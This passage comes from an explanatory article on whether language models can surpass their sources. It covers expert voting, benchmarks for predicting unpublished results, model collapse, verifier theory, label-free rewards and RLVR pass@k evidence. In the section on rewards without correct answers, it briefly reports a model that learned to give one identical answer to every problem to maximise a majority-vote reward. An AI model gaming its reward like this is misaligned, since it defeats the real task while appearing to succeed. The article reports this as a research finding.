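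Even the successful models may not have played any move that was new to their sources. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

### Combining what different people know

A vote is only one way to combine sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three modes of transcendence: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. To control exactly what each source knew, they created a fictional world by taking the structure of a real database, with about 54,500 facts linking 25,000 people, places and other things, and replacing every name with an invented one. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs of simple sentences, such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." They fine-tuned a small language model on these paragraphs and had it complete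 facts from the database.

Denoising is the majority vote from the chess experiment. In one test, each expert knew 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at temperature zero, but its accuracy stayed close to 20% at temperature 1.

In the yes/no example, the majority did worse than the individual experts, who were right 40% of the time, because all the mistaken votes went to the same answer. When the question is where somebody died, the mistaken votes scatter over many places. About 20 experts agree on the right place and each wrong place gets only a few votes, so the right answer can win without getting more than half the votes.

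In reality, people who know little about a subject often share the same misconception, so their votes do not scatter. Selection can still work if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions right and 50% of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer does the reverse. Each averages 70% over both subjects. If the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the cryptographer writes 80% of the text about cryptography, a model that copies this mixture gets

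$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82$$

of the questions right in both subjects. It transcends both experts even at temperature 1. The proof that a perfect imitator cannot do this assumed that everyone contributes equally on every question.

For the selection experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert better knowledge of some areas than of others. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy rose as experts kept more closely to their own areas. But even at the loosest setting, experts were five times as likely to write down a fact from an area they knew completely as one from an area they knew nothing about. On the internet, by contrast, people who know little about a subject can write a great deal about it.

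A model must generalize to answer a question that no single expert can answer. One expert might know who wrote a film, and another might know which award that writer won, but neither can say which award the film's writer received. Abreu and colleagues call this a two-hop question. They trained a larger, billion-parameter model on paragraphs of single facts and on 80,000 two-hop facts that lay within a single expert's knowledge. They tested it on two-hop questions that needed facts from two experts.

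The model knew nearly all the individual facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly. Guessing the most common answer of the right type would have scored 20%. Rewording the paragraphs in varied ways raised the score to 37%. When the model learned to write down the intermediate step (the writer's name) before answering, it scored more than 60%. Writing the step down splits the question into two that experts have already answered, so the model can select from their answers instead of having to generalize.

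Abreu and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a model might learn to combine facts. A model can store every two-hop answer separately, or it can store the single facts and a rule for joining them. If training favors the simplest solution that fits the data, the model should switch to the rule once the two-hop examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the rule's added complexity. Their training set had more two-hop examples than the database had single facts, yet the model still failed on most of the test questions when it answered directly. Either the rule is hard for a network to learn, or training favors simplicity less strongly than the theory assumes.

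People have made discoveries by joining facts in this way. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson connected papers reporting that fish oil makes blood less viscous with others reporting unusually viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Based on this reading, he proposed fish oil as a treatment. The hypothesis still had to be tested in patients, and a small clinical trial later gave it some support.

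### Predicting results that nobody has published

In the invented world, every fact was true or false and the links between facts were exact. Scientific papers are noisier and often disagree. If a model can combine them anyway, it should be able to predict the results of experiments it has not read about.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) compared models with neuroscientists on a benchmark called BrainBench. Each question paired a real abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a version in which the result had been changed. The models chose the version to which they assigned the higher probability, and they were right 81.4% of the time on average. The 171 neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time, or 66.2% when counting only answers from those with the most expertise on the question. The models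 did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result, so they must have been using the background and methods as well.

A model may score highly on BrainBench without reasoning about an experiment as a neuroscientist would. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also excelled at the test. They had presumably learned which methods and results tend to occur together, which helps with prediction but may not involve any understanding of the brain.

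The papers might also have been in the models' training data. Luo and colleagues checked for memorisation by looking for passages that a model predicted far better than their wording would suggest. They found signs of memorisation in the Gettysburg Address but not in the BrainBench questions. However, the check may miss a paper that appeared only once in the training data, because papers inside and outside the training set gave similar results for models whose training data are public. A more reassuring result is that the models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, even though preprints of the earlier papers were more likely to be in the training data.

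Later tests do more to prevent models from having already seen the answers. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether models could predict which of two AI research ideas would perform better on a set of benchmarks. At least one idea in each test pair came out after the model's training data ended. GPT-4.1 performed at about chance until they fine-tuned it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons, which raised its accuracy to 77%. Their system was also right 63.6% of the time on 35 ideas from unpublished projects. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar gain from fine-tuning small models, which matched or beat frontier models.

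Wen and colleagues compared their system with human experts on 45 pairs from language research. The system got 64.4% right and a majority vote of five experts got 48.9%, a difference of only seven pairs. Voting didn't help these experts much because their individual judgements were probably close to guesses. They agreed with their own group's majority 75.1% of the time, compared with 69% for five people tossing coins.

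Choosing between two written options is easier than predicting what will happen. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, without web search, on 405 questions drawn from recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some questions were multiple-choice, and others required a number or an explanation. The models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. Background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points, but background the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it.

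The best protection against leaked answers is to use experiments whose results are not public. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 16 tasks from unpublished laboratory work, including measurements of antibodies, chemical reactions and battery electrolytes. Current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had up to eight hours to search the web, write code and run calculations before ranking the experiments in each task by predicted outcome. Twelve of the 13 model configurations ranked the unpublished results significantly better than chance. Existing knowledge therefore contains information about unreported measurements, and models can extract some of it.

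They are still far from replacing the measurements. On 100 further tasks from published papers, the best configuration scored 0.478 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and random rankings average 0. Tu and colleagues had chosen most of these tasks partly for their difficulty, which they judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's scores in a pilot, so the score would probably be higher on a random sample of experiments. GPT-6 Astra typically took almost five times as long at its highest effort setting as at medium effort, but its rankings were not noticeably better.

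Predicting the course of research differs from predicting a measurement. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested models on 4,760 scientific advances. For advances published after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 picked the approach that had worked from four options 79.2% of the time. It scored only about four points higher on earlier advances, so it was probably not relying much on memory. But when asked whether a described advance would happen, it was right only 49.1% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. Whether an advance happens depends partly on what researchers decide to attempt and when they publish.

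Some of these failures come from poor use of the evidence. When people and GPT-4o received the same background material on AI research, the people answered 73.0% of the yes/no questions correctly and GPT-4o 52.5%. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and the people answered after many of the events had happened. Wu and colleagues told them to skip any questions they recognised, but some of the rest may still have been familiar.

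### Shared errors and missing facts

The 98% figure for 101 experts depends on their mistakes being independent. Suppose instead that they all learned from the same textbook, which is wrong on 20% of the questions. If each expert repeats the textbook's errors and gets 75% of the other questions right, each is still right 60% of the time overall. But the majority can be right at most 80% of the time, however many experts vote.

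Language models share many of their errors, probably because they learn from much of the same text. On BrainBench, the difficulty of questions had an average correlation of 0.75 between two models, but 0.15 between a model and the human experts. Pairing a model with a person should therefore cancel more mistakes than pairing two models. Tu and colleagues found a similar pattern in current systems, whose rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measured results. The rankings often relied on the assumption that an outcome would steadily rise or fall with some property of the materials, and averaging them would not remove a shared assumption.

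In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models had to choose experiments, including which ligand to use. A ligand is a molecule that binds to a metal catalyst and changes how it works. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, which come from different companies, both consistently avoided the best ligand. Giving them tools or time to reason did not change this, and taking a vote between them would not have helped because both made the same mistake.

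Voting also cannot supply a fact that no source implies, such as the speed of the unmeasured enzyme, because the information bound still applies.

Experts seem to know fairly well which results can be predicted from the existing literature. In the study by Sehwag and colleagues, experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated impossible to answer without an experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models also did better on the questions the experts rated predictable. But when the models rated the questions themselves, they were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, so a chemist could not use their ratings to decide which experiments to skip.

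## Training on a model's own output without an outside check

A developer that runs short of human text can have a model write more. Training on that text is a loop in which the model generates outputs, someone or something selects some of them, and the developer trains the model or its successor on those. The generated text depends on the model's weights, random numbers and the prompt. Of these, only the prompt can add new information about the world, such as an article the model has never seen. Retraining only moves information from the text into the weights. So unless the prompts contain new material, any new information must come from the selection. If the model does its own selecting, the loop can help the model use its existing information better, but it can also destroy that information.

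### Model collapse

The simplest generative model is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a mean and a variance. Suppose a statistician fits one to $n$ measurements, draws $n$ new numbers from the fitted curve, throws the measurements away, fits a second curve to the new numbers, and carries on like this. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the estimate is slightly too low on average:

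$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2_{t+1} \mid \hat\sigma^2_t] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\hat\sigma^2_t$$

With $n = 100$, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation, and after 100 generations about 37% of it remains. The median run keeps only about 13%, but a few runs with a large variance pull the average up.

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) remove the downward bias by assuming that the statistician knows the true mean, which makes each variance estimate correct on average. They prove that the variance still almost certainly shrinks towards zero if the process goes on long enough. The errors multiply, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value.

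The curve also drifts. If the variance is known to be 1 and only the mean is estimated, the expected squared error grows by $1/n$ per generation. With $n = 100$, it reaches 1 after 100 generations, so the estimate is typically off by about one standard deviation. Xu and colleagues show that doubling the sample every generation, starting from $n$, keeps the expected squared error below $2/n$ indefinitely. Larger samples reduce the error added in each generation but don't correct errors inherited from earlier ones.

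Ilia Shumailov and colleagues brought model collapse to wide attention with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They analysed the Gaussian case and also fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on the previous generation's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

When a language model's output loses variance, it loses rare words, unusual facts and minority styles. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes three sources of error that build up over the generations: a finite sample misses rare cases, the model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best version of the model. Sampling at low temperature makes the loss of rare text worse. It removed blunders from the chess models that learned from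 amateurs, but it also removes uncommon output that is correct.

### Keeping the original data

The statistician in the example threw the measurements away, which developers have no reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared discarding the old data at each generation with keeping them and adding new data. They pre-trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data were synthetic. Each new model was trained from scratch, either on its predecessor's stories alone or on the original stories plus those from all earlier generations.

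With replacement, the error on held-out stories rose from one generation to the next, and it rose faster when the models generated text at a lower temperature. With accumulation, the error stayed level or fell. Accumulation also gives later models more text, so the researchers tried replacing the data with equally large sets of purely synthetic stories. The error still rose, but more slowly.

They explain the difference with linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from $d$ inputs. Every generation adds $T$ examples with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The expected error after $n$ generations is

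$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n \qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2}$$

After ten generations, replacing the data each time has multiplied the original error by 10, while accumulating the data has multiplied it by 1.55. With accumulation, the multiplier never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, because generation $i$ supplies only a fraction $1/i$ of the data, so its noise adds only $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error.

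Xie and Hu write that collapse is inevitable in models trained only on synthetic data and is generally considered irreversible. That fits the replacement results, but a developer who kept the original data can train on it again. Accumulation also has limits. In the regression model, the factor of 1.64 is larger than 1, so no later generation is better than the first. In a test with photographs of faces, the error kept rising slowly even with accumulation, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

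### When judging is easier than generating

To improve, the model needs a better way of choosing what to train on, and sometimes it can supply one itself. For example, it takes some searching to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633, but only one multiplication to check 89 × 97. A model that guesses many pairs, multiplies them and trains on those that work could become better at factoring without being given any answers.

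The **generation–verification gap** measures how much a model could gain this way. It is the average quality of the answers that the model's own judgement selects, minus the average quality of all the answers it generates. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Yuda Song and colleagues found that the gap grew with pre-training compute for some ways of judging. They found almost no gap on factual trivia, where recognising the right answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. When they repeated the loop, the gains ran out within a few rounds.

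Audrey Huang and colleagues, also in 2024, called the process sharpening. Training moves probability towards answers that the model already rates highly, so the model can immediately give an answer it would otherwise have to search for. This reduces later computation and can produce correct answers that the model rarely gave before. It adds no information about an unmeasured enzyme, and if the model rates wrong answers highly, sharpening makes them more frequent.

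A model may also be unable to recognise its best answers. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a small network to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was within 1% of the truth for 60.4% of the matrices. The candidate the network rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2% of them, slightly less than the 20.2% it achieved by generating a single answer. The network therefore could not identify most of its good answers without a verifier. However, probability is a crude way to judge answers, and a network that could multiply matrices would have had a better one.

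In self-correction, a model is prompted to review and revise its own answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2024) reported that models such as GPT-4 became less accurate on reasoning problems when they revised their answers without outside feedback. Some earlier studies that reported gains had used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, so the model never changed an answer that was already right.

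Later work suggests that part of the problem is getting the model to look for errors. Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own partial answer. The 14 models tested, none of which had been trained for extended reasoning, often corrected the user's mistake but left their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of this difference. Models trained for extended reasoning are better at catching their own errors, but that training usually rewards correct final answers, so it usually depends on outside feedback.

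### Rewards without correct answers

Reinforcement learning can also replace correct answers with another signal, the simplest of which is a majority vote. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program rewards every attempt that reaches the most common answer. If 60% of the attempts are right, the reward pushes that share up, but it does the same for a mistake that 60% of them make. Votes from copies of one model are also less useful than votes from independent people because the copies tend to make the same mistakes, like the experts who shared a faulty textbook.

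Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, compared several such rewards on Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. Their own reward ignores the answer and looks at the shape of the reasoning. A program groups similar steps and draws a link between two groups whenever a step from one follows a step from the other. If $C$ measures how tightly neighbouring groups are linked and $L$ is the average number of links between two groups, the reward is

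$$\frac{C}{2} + \frac{1}{1+L}$$

| Reward used in training | Average score on the four tests |
|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 64.5% |
| Correct answers | 71.7% |
| Low uncertainty in the model's outputs | 71.5% |
| Agreement with the majority | 71.1% |
| Shape of the reasoning | 72.2% |

Label-free training did as well as training with the correct answers. But the reward formula does not depend on whether an argument is true, so a false argument of the right shape would earn the full reward. Such a reward seems unlikely to teach the model new mathematics. More likely, all four rewards brought out reasoning that Qwen3-4B could already do, which would also explain why their results were within about one percentage point of each other. Wang and colleagues tested only one model, so the result may not hold for models with less mathematical training.

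A majority vote also works only when separate answers can match. Two good business plans may not share a single sentence, so Wang and colleagues could not use the vote for open-ended tasks. Even when answers can match, the gains may not last. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues found that rewarding the majority answer at first raised accuracy about as much as rewarding the correct answer. After longer training, accuracy collapsed because the model had begun to give the same final answer to every problem. This earned it the highest possible reward, since all its attempts agreed.

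### How good a verifier has to be

An outside verifier ties the reward to something other than the model's own opinion, but most verifiers make mistakes. Feng and colleagues work out how many mistakes are tolerable in a simple case. Suppose a generator labels examples "yes" or "no" and is wrong with probability $p$. The verifier keeps a correct label with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. The correct labels outnumber the wrong ones in the selected data if

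$$(1-p)\,\phi > p\,\psi, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad p < p_* = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

A verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones has a $p_*$ of 0.75. It can make data usable from a generator that is wrong 70% of the time, even though only 56% of the labels it keeps will be correct. Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the selected labels becomes perfectly accurate when the generator's error rate $p$ is below $p_*$ and perfectly wrong when it is above. Much as in voting among independent experts, a small majority of correct labels is enough if the mistakes have no pattern that the classifier can learn. Language models often repeat the same mistakes, so they are unlikely to reach either extreme.

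The effect was milder in the eigenvalue network. A new network trained on 10 million unverified answers did worse than the generator that produced them, despite having 50 times as much training data. Filtering the answers with an exact verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. With a faulty verifier, the new network still beat the generator once $p_*$ reached about 0.65, which corresponds to keeping every correct answer and a little over half of the wrong ones.

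Feng and colleagues also found that a stronger model isn't always a better verifier. They had Llama-2 write news summaries and trained it on a selection of them. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, yet selecting with Llama-3 helped no more than choosing at random. Llama-2's own selection produced a model better than the original. A verifier has to rank a particular generator's outputs well, which is a different skill from writing good outputs.

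Llama-2 had originally learned from an eighth of the news articles but wrote summaries for all of them, so its prompts included articles that were new to it. Feng and colleagues attribute its seemingly unaided improvement to this wider choice of articles. In the eigenvalue task, the network could only choose among answers to the same question, and it gained nothing from its own selections.

### Where repeated retraining ends up

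*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a model is repeatedly retrained on its own output, filtered by a verifier with a systematic bias. Suppose a model estimates a length as 10.4 when the true value is 10, and the verifier accepts only numbers close to 10.1. The model generates numbers scattered around 10.4, and the verifier accepts more of the low ones than the high ones. Refitting to the accepted numbers might move the estimate to 10.3, and later rounds bring it closer to 10.1. That is a large improvement on 10.4, but a model that started at 10.05 would also end up at 10.1, farther from the true value than where it began.

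Yi and colleagues prove this for linear regression. The model estimates a list of coefficients $\theta^*$ from real data, and the verifier accepts a synthetic example if it is close enough to what another list, $\theta_c$, would predict. They call $\theta_c$ the verifier's knowledge centre. The verifier never reveals $\theta_c$ and only accepts or rejects. Along any one direction, and leaving out the noise variance and a small remainder, the squared error before and after a single round is

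$$\text{before: } \frac{1}{\mu^2} \qquad\qquad \text{after: } \frac{m}{n_1} + b^2 + \frac{bc + m^2}{\mu^2}$$

Here $\mu^2$ grows with the amount of real data, $n_1$ is the number of accepted synthetic examples, and $m$, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which filtering shrinks random error. The terms $b$ and $c$ come from the verifier's bias and are zero if it has none. Retraining helps when the second expression is smaller than the first. With an unbiased verifier, $m = 0.8$ and $\mu^2 = 100$, this requires more than 222 accepted examples. With a biased verifier, $b^2$ remains however many examples the developer generates. Because $1/\mu^2$ falls as real data accumulate, the verifier must be less biased for retraining to help a model that started with more real data.

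Let $D_k$ be the expected squared distance between the model's coefficients after $k$ rounds and the verifier's centre. It shrinks from round to round:

$$D_k \le \rho^{2k} D_0 + \text{sampling noise}, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1$$

If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the sampling noise also vanishes and the model converges to the verifier's centre, $\theta_c$. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit. The remaining squared error is $\|\theta_c - \theta^*\|^2$, so in the long run the loop improves the model only if $\theta_c$ is closer to the truth, $\theta^*$, than the original model was. With an unbiased verifier, the model converges to the truth. A small bias produces early gains that level off or partly reverse, and a large bias makes the model worse. A developer therefore cannot assume from early gains that further rounds will help.

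Yi and colleagues found similar patterns outside regression. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its images that a verifier rated most realistic. On a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the retrained generator scored 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on 60,000 real digits. Retraining without the verifier made the generator much worse. But the best verifier had been trained on those 60,000 digits, so its choices passed on information from images outside the generator's training set. Verifiers trained on fewer digits produced smaller gains, and some made the generator worse.

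In this theory, the verifier only has to give yes-or-no verdicts, but thousands of them can provide a lot of information about $\theta_c$. They provide no information about the truth beyond what went into $\theta_c$, which is a version of the data processing inequality for verifiers.

### Exact but too strict

Even an unbiased verifier can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a verifier that measures the error of each synthetic answer exactly and accepts answers whose error is below a threshold $\delta$. Lowering the threshold can raise the final error because it leaves fewer examples and may favour questions that the model could already answer.

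The randomness of the generated answers also matters, and an intermediate amount is best. Suppose the model's prediction is too high by 2, and the verifier accepts errors up to 0.5. With almost no randomness, every answer to that question is about 2 too high and fails. With more randomness, some answers land near the truth, and training on them corrects the prediction. Too much randomness wastes most of the answers and makes the fit noisier. Sheen and Zhou confirmed both effects on real data, using a model that scores how similar two sentences are. The error was lowest at an intermediate threshold and an intermediate amount of randomness, although the human scores they used for checking were somewhat noisy.

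They also analyse repeated rounds. If $\tilde\sigma$ is the scale of the randomness, and $\delta$ is small enough compared with it, each round multiplies the original model's contribution to the upper bound on the squared error by

$$\frac{2}{9}\left(\frac{\delta}{\tilde\sigma}\right)^4$$

The original error therefore shrinks very quickly, leaving sampling error, which falls as the developer generates more examples per round. If the threshold is loose compared with the randomness, the number of rounds needed to remove a fixed share of the original error is at least proportional to $(\delta/\tilde\sigma)^2$. The result assumes that every coefficient is retrained. When some stay frozen, as in many forms of fine-tuning that use less compute, their errors can limit the improvement.

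### The outside signal in SEAL

SEAL, a system from MIT, relies on a verifier that is easy to overlook. The Decoder's *Researchers say they may have found a ladder* describes it as a way for language models to improve themselves "without outside help". The model writes self-edits, which are new training data or instructions for its own fine-tuning. The system fine-tunes the model on each self-edit, uses a test as the verifier, and trains the model to write more self-edits like those that raised its test score.

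In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B read a passage, wrote down implications of it and trained on them. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, compared with 33.5% when it had trained on the passage alone. The text it wrote was even slightly more useful for training than text written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. However, the experiment also relied on information from outside the model. The passages supplied the facts, and the questions came from SQuAD, a public dataset for which paid workers had written questions about Wikipedia passages and marked the answers. The system used those answers to score the model and decide which of its training texts to reward.

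After SEAL's training, the model can write useful self-edits for a new passage without anyone supplying questions about it. But if the passage is wrong, the self-edits will be wrong too, and nothing in the system would detect the error. The method is also slow, because testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. And when the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones fell.

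## Reinforcement learning with exact checkers: new abilities or better selection

A model that judges its own attempts can reward its own mistakes. An exact checker doesn't share the model's mistakes, because it applies fixed rules to a proof, a program or a numerical answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on the checker's results, and it often raises scores in mathematics and programming substantially. Researchers disagree about whether the model has learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or now gives on its first attempt solutions it previously found in, say, one of fifty attempts. In the second case, the gains stop once the model reliably gives the best answers it could already produce.

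### One training update

Most of the experiments on this question use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An update works like this:

1. The training program picks a problem $x$ and has the model attempt it several times, say 16. The model samples its tokens at random, so the attempts $y_1, \dots, y_{16}$ differ.
2. The checker gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the final answer is right (or the code passes its tests) and 0 if not.
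3. The program compares each reward with the group's average $\bar r$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$. The result is the attempt's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

4. The program changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces attempt $y_i$, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of weight change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

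If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. The checker tests only the end result, and every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. An unsound step therefore also becomes more probable if the attempt still reaches the right answer.

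If all 16 attempts fail, the average and the standard deviation are both 0, and so is every $r_i - \bar r$. Programmers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by 0, so every advantage is 0 and the problem has no effect on the weights. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens most often with the problems on which the model most needs a new idea. A group in which every attempt succeeds has no effect either, which is why Microsoft AI dropped problems that were too hard or too easy for its model.

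When a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, a group of 16 attempts contains no success with probability $(1-p)^{16}$. At $p = 1\%$, 85% of groups contain no success, but the model can still learn from the other 15%, which do produce an update. If $p$ is practically zero, the model needs help from something other than its own attempts.

### Counting many attempts

To find out whether a model could already solve a problem before training, researchers give it many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For one problem with success probability $p$, its expected value is

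$$1-(1-p)^k$$

In practice nobody knows $p$. Researchers draw a larger number of attempts $n$, count the correct ones $c$, and calculate what share of all possible selections of $k$ attempts would include a correct one:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Training can make a model far better at pass@1 and worse at pass@256. Suppose that before training, a model has a 2% chance of solving any problem in a test on each attempt. After training, it has an 80% chance on half of the problems and never solves the other half. Its pass@1 rises from 2% to 40%, while its pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%. At large $k$, the score depends mostly on the hardest problems, and solving a problem reliably instead of rarely adds almost nothing to it.

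A model's support is the set of solutions it produces often enough to be found within a feasible number of samples. Pass@k at large $k$ estimates how many problems have a solution in the support, but it is only a proxy for ability. If 128 attempts at a problem all fail, the chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as about 2.3%. A right answer can also be a lucky guess. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit a given answer within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Work by Xumeng Wen and colleagues suggests that comparisons between models can change when the reasoning has to be correct as well as the answer. Someone without a checker cannot tell which of 256 answers is right, so a model with a high pass@256 may be of little use to them.

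### The evidence for better selection

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made pass@k central to the dispute. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models scored higher at $k=1$, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at $k=128$.

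In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others:

| GRPO training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The same pattern shows up in individual problems. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model found correct answers to 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained version found 19, all of them among the 23. On a sample of programming problems, the starting model had also solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

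Yue and colleagues attribute this to how the model explores. It chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and its pre-training steers it towards text that makes sense. An attempt that strays far from what the model would normally write is usually nonsense and fails, so the updates mostly strengthen solutions the model already tends to produce. They tested this on only two AIME problems, by measuring the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. Those solutions were about as probable as the ones the base model itself was most likely to write.

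The evidence that RLVR failed to widen coverage is stronger than the evidence that it narrowed it. Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms early in training. The trained models' pass@256 scores on the 821 problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's 69.1%. Scores fell clearly only when training with GRPO continued. Less varied output explains part of the fall, but the trained model still scored below the base model when Yue and colleagues raised its temperature to make its output equally random.

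They also checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. The base model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and to five of the six they could judge clearly among the hardest AIME problems. Their standard may have been lenient. One of the two AIME solutions they print as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later subtracts 805 instead of 905. It reaches the right answer only because the two errors cancel.

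The starting models also caught up in programming, which is stronger evidence because passing a full set of tests by luck is much harder.

### What changes inside the model

A model can also score higher by presenting its answers differently. Du, Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) with a reward that required the right number in a specified wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags. They then graded the model once by that rule and once ignoring the wrapper.

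| | Before training | After a short run |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the right wrapper | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| Right answer in any form | 27.5% | 30.8% |
| Any answer in the right wrapper | 9.2% | 53.3% |

Accuracy more than tripled by the strict measure, but the model reached the right answer only slightly more often. Du and colleagues then examined the network with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activity into features that people can try to label. The features that training had strengthened were mostly associated with arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. When the researchers boosted these features in the untrained model, its strict score rose to 19.2%, about the same as after training.

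They also took 29 GSM8K problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but got right after RLVR. With random sampling, the untrained model solved these problems in 23.5% of single attempts, and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This is clear evidence that RLVR improved selection, but GSM8K is an easy test for a model specialised in mathematics, so few of its problems could have been beyond the untrained model's ability.

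Other results from the same study suggest that training did more than improve formatting and selection. After 2,000 further training steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when correct answers were counted regardless of wrapper. Du and colleagues also identified a small group of features on which the trained model's arithmetic depends. Switching them off cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, but boosting them in an untrained model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that training had added. In another comparison, worked examples in the prompt raised an untrained model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that RLVR reached without examples. On the harder MATH-500 test, the examples raised the score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, whereas RLVR reached 61.4%.

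### Longer training and new combinations

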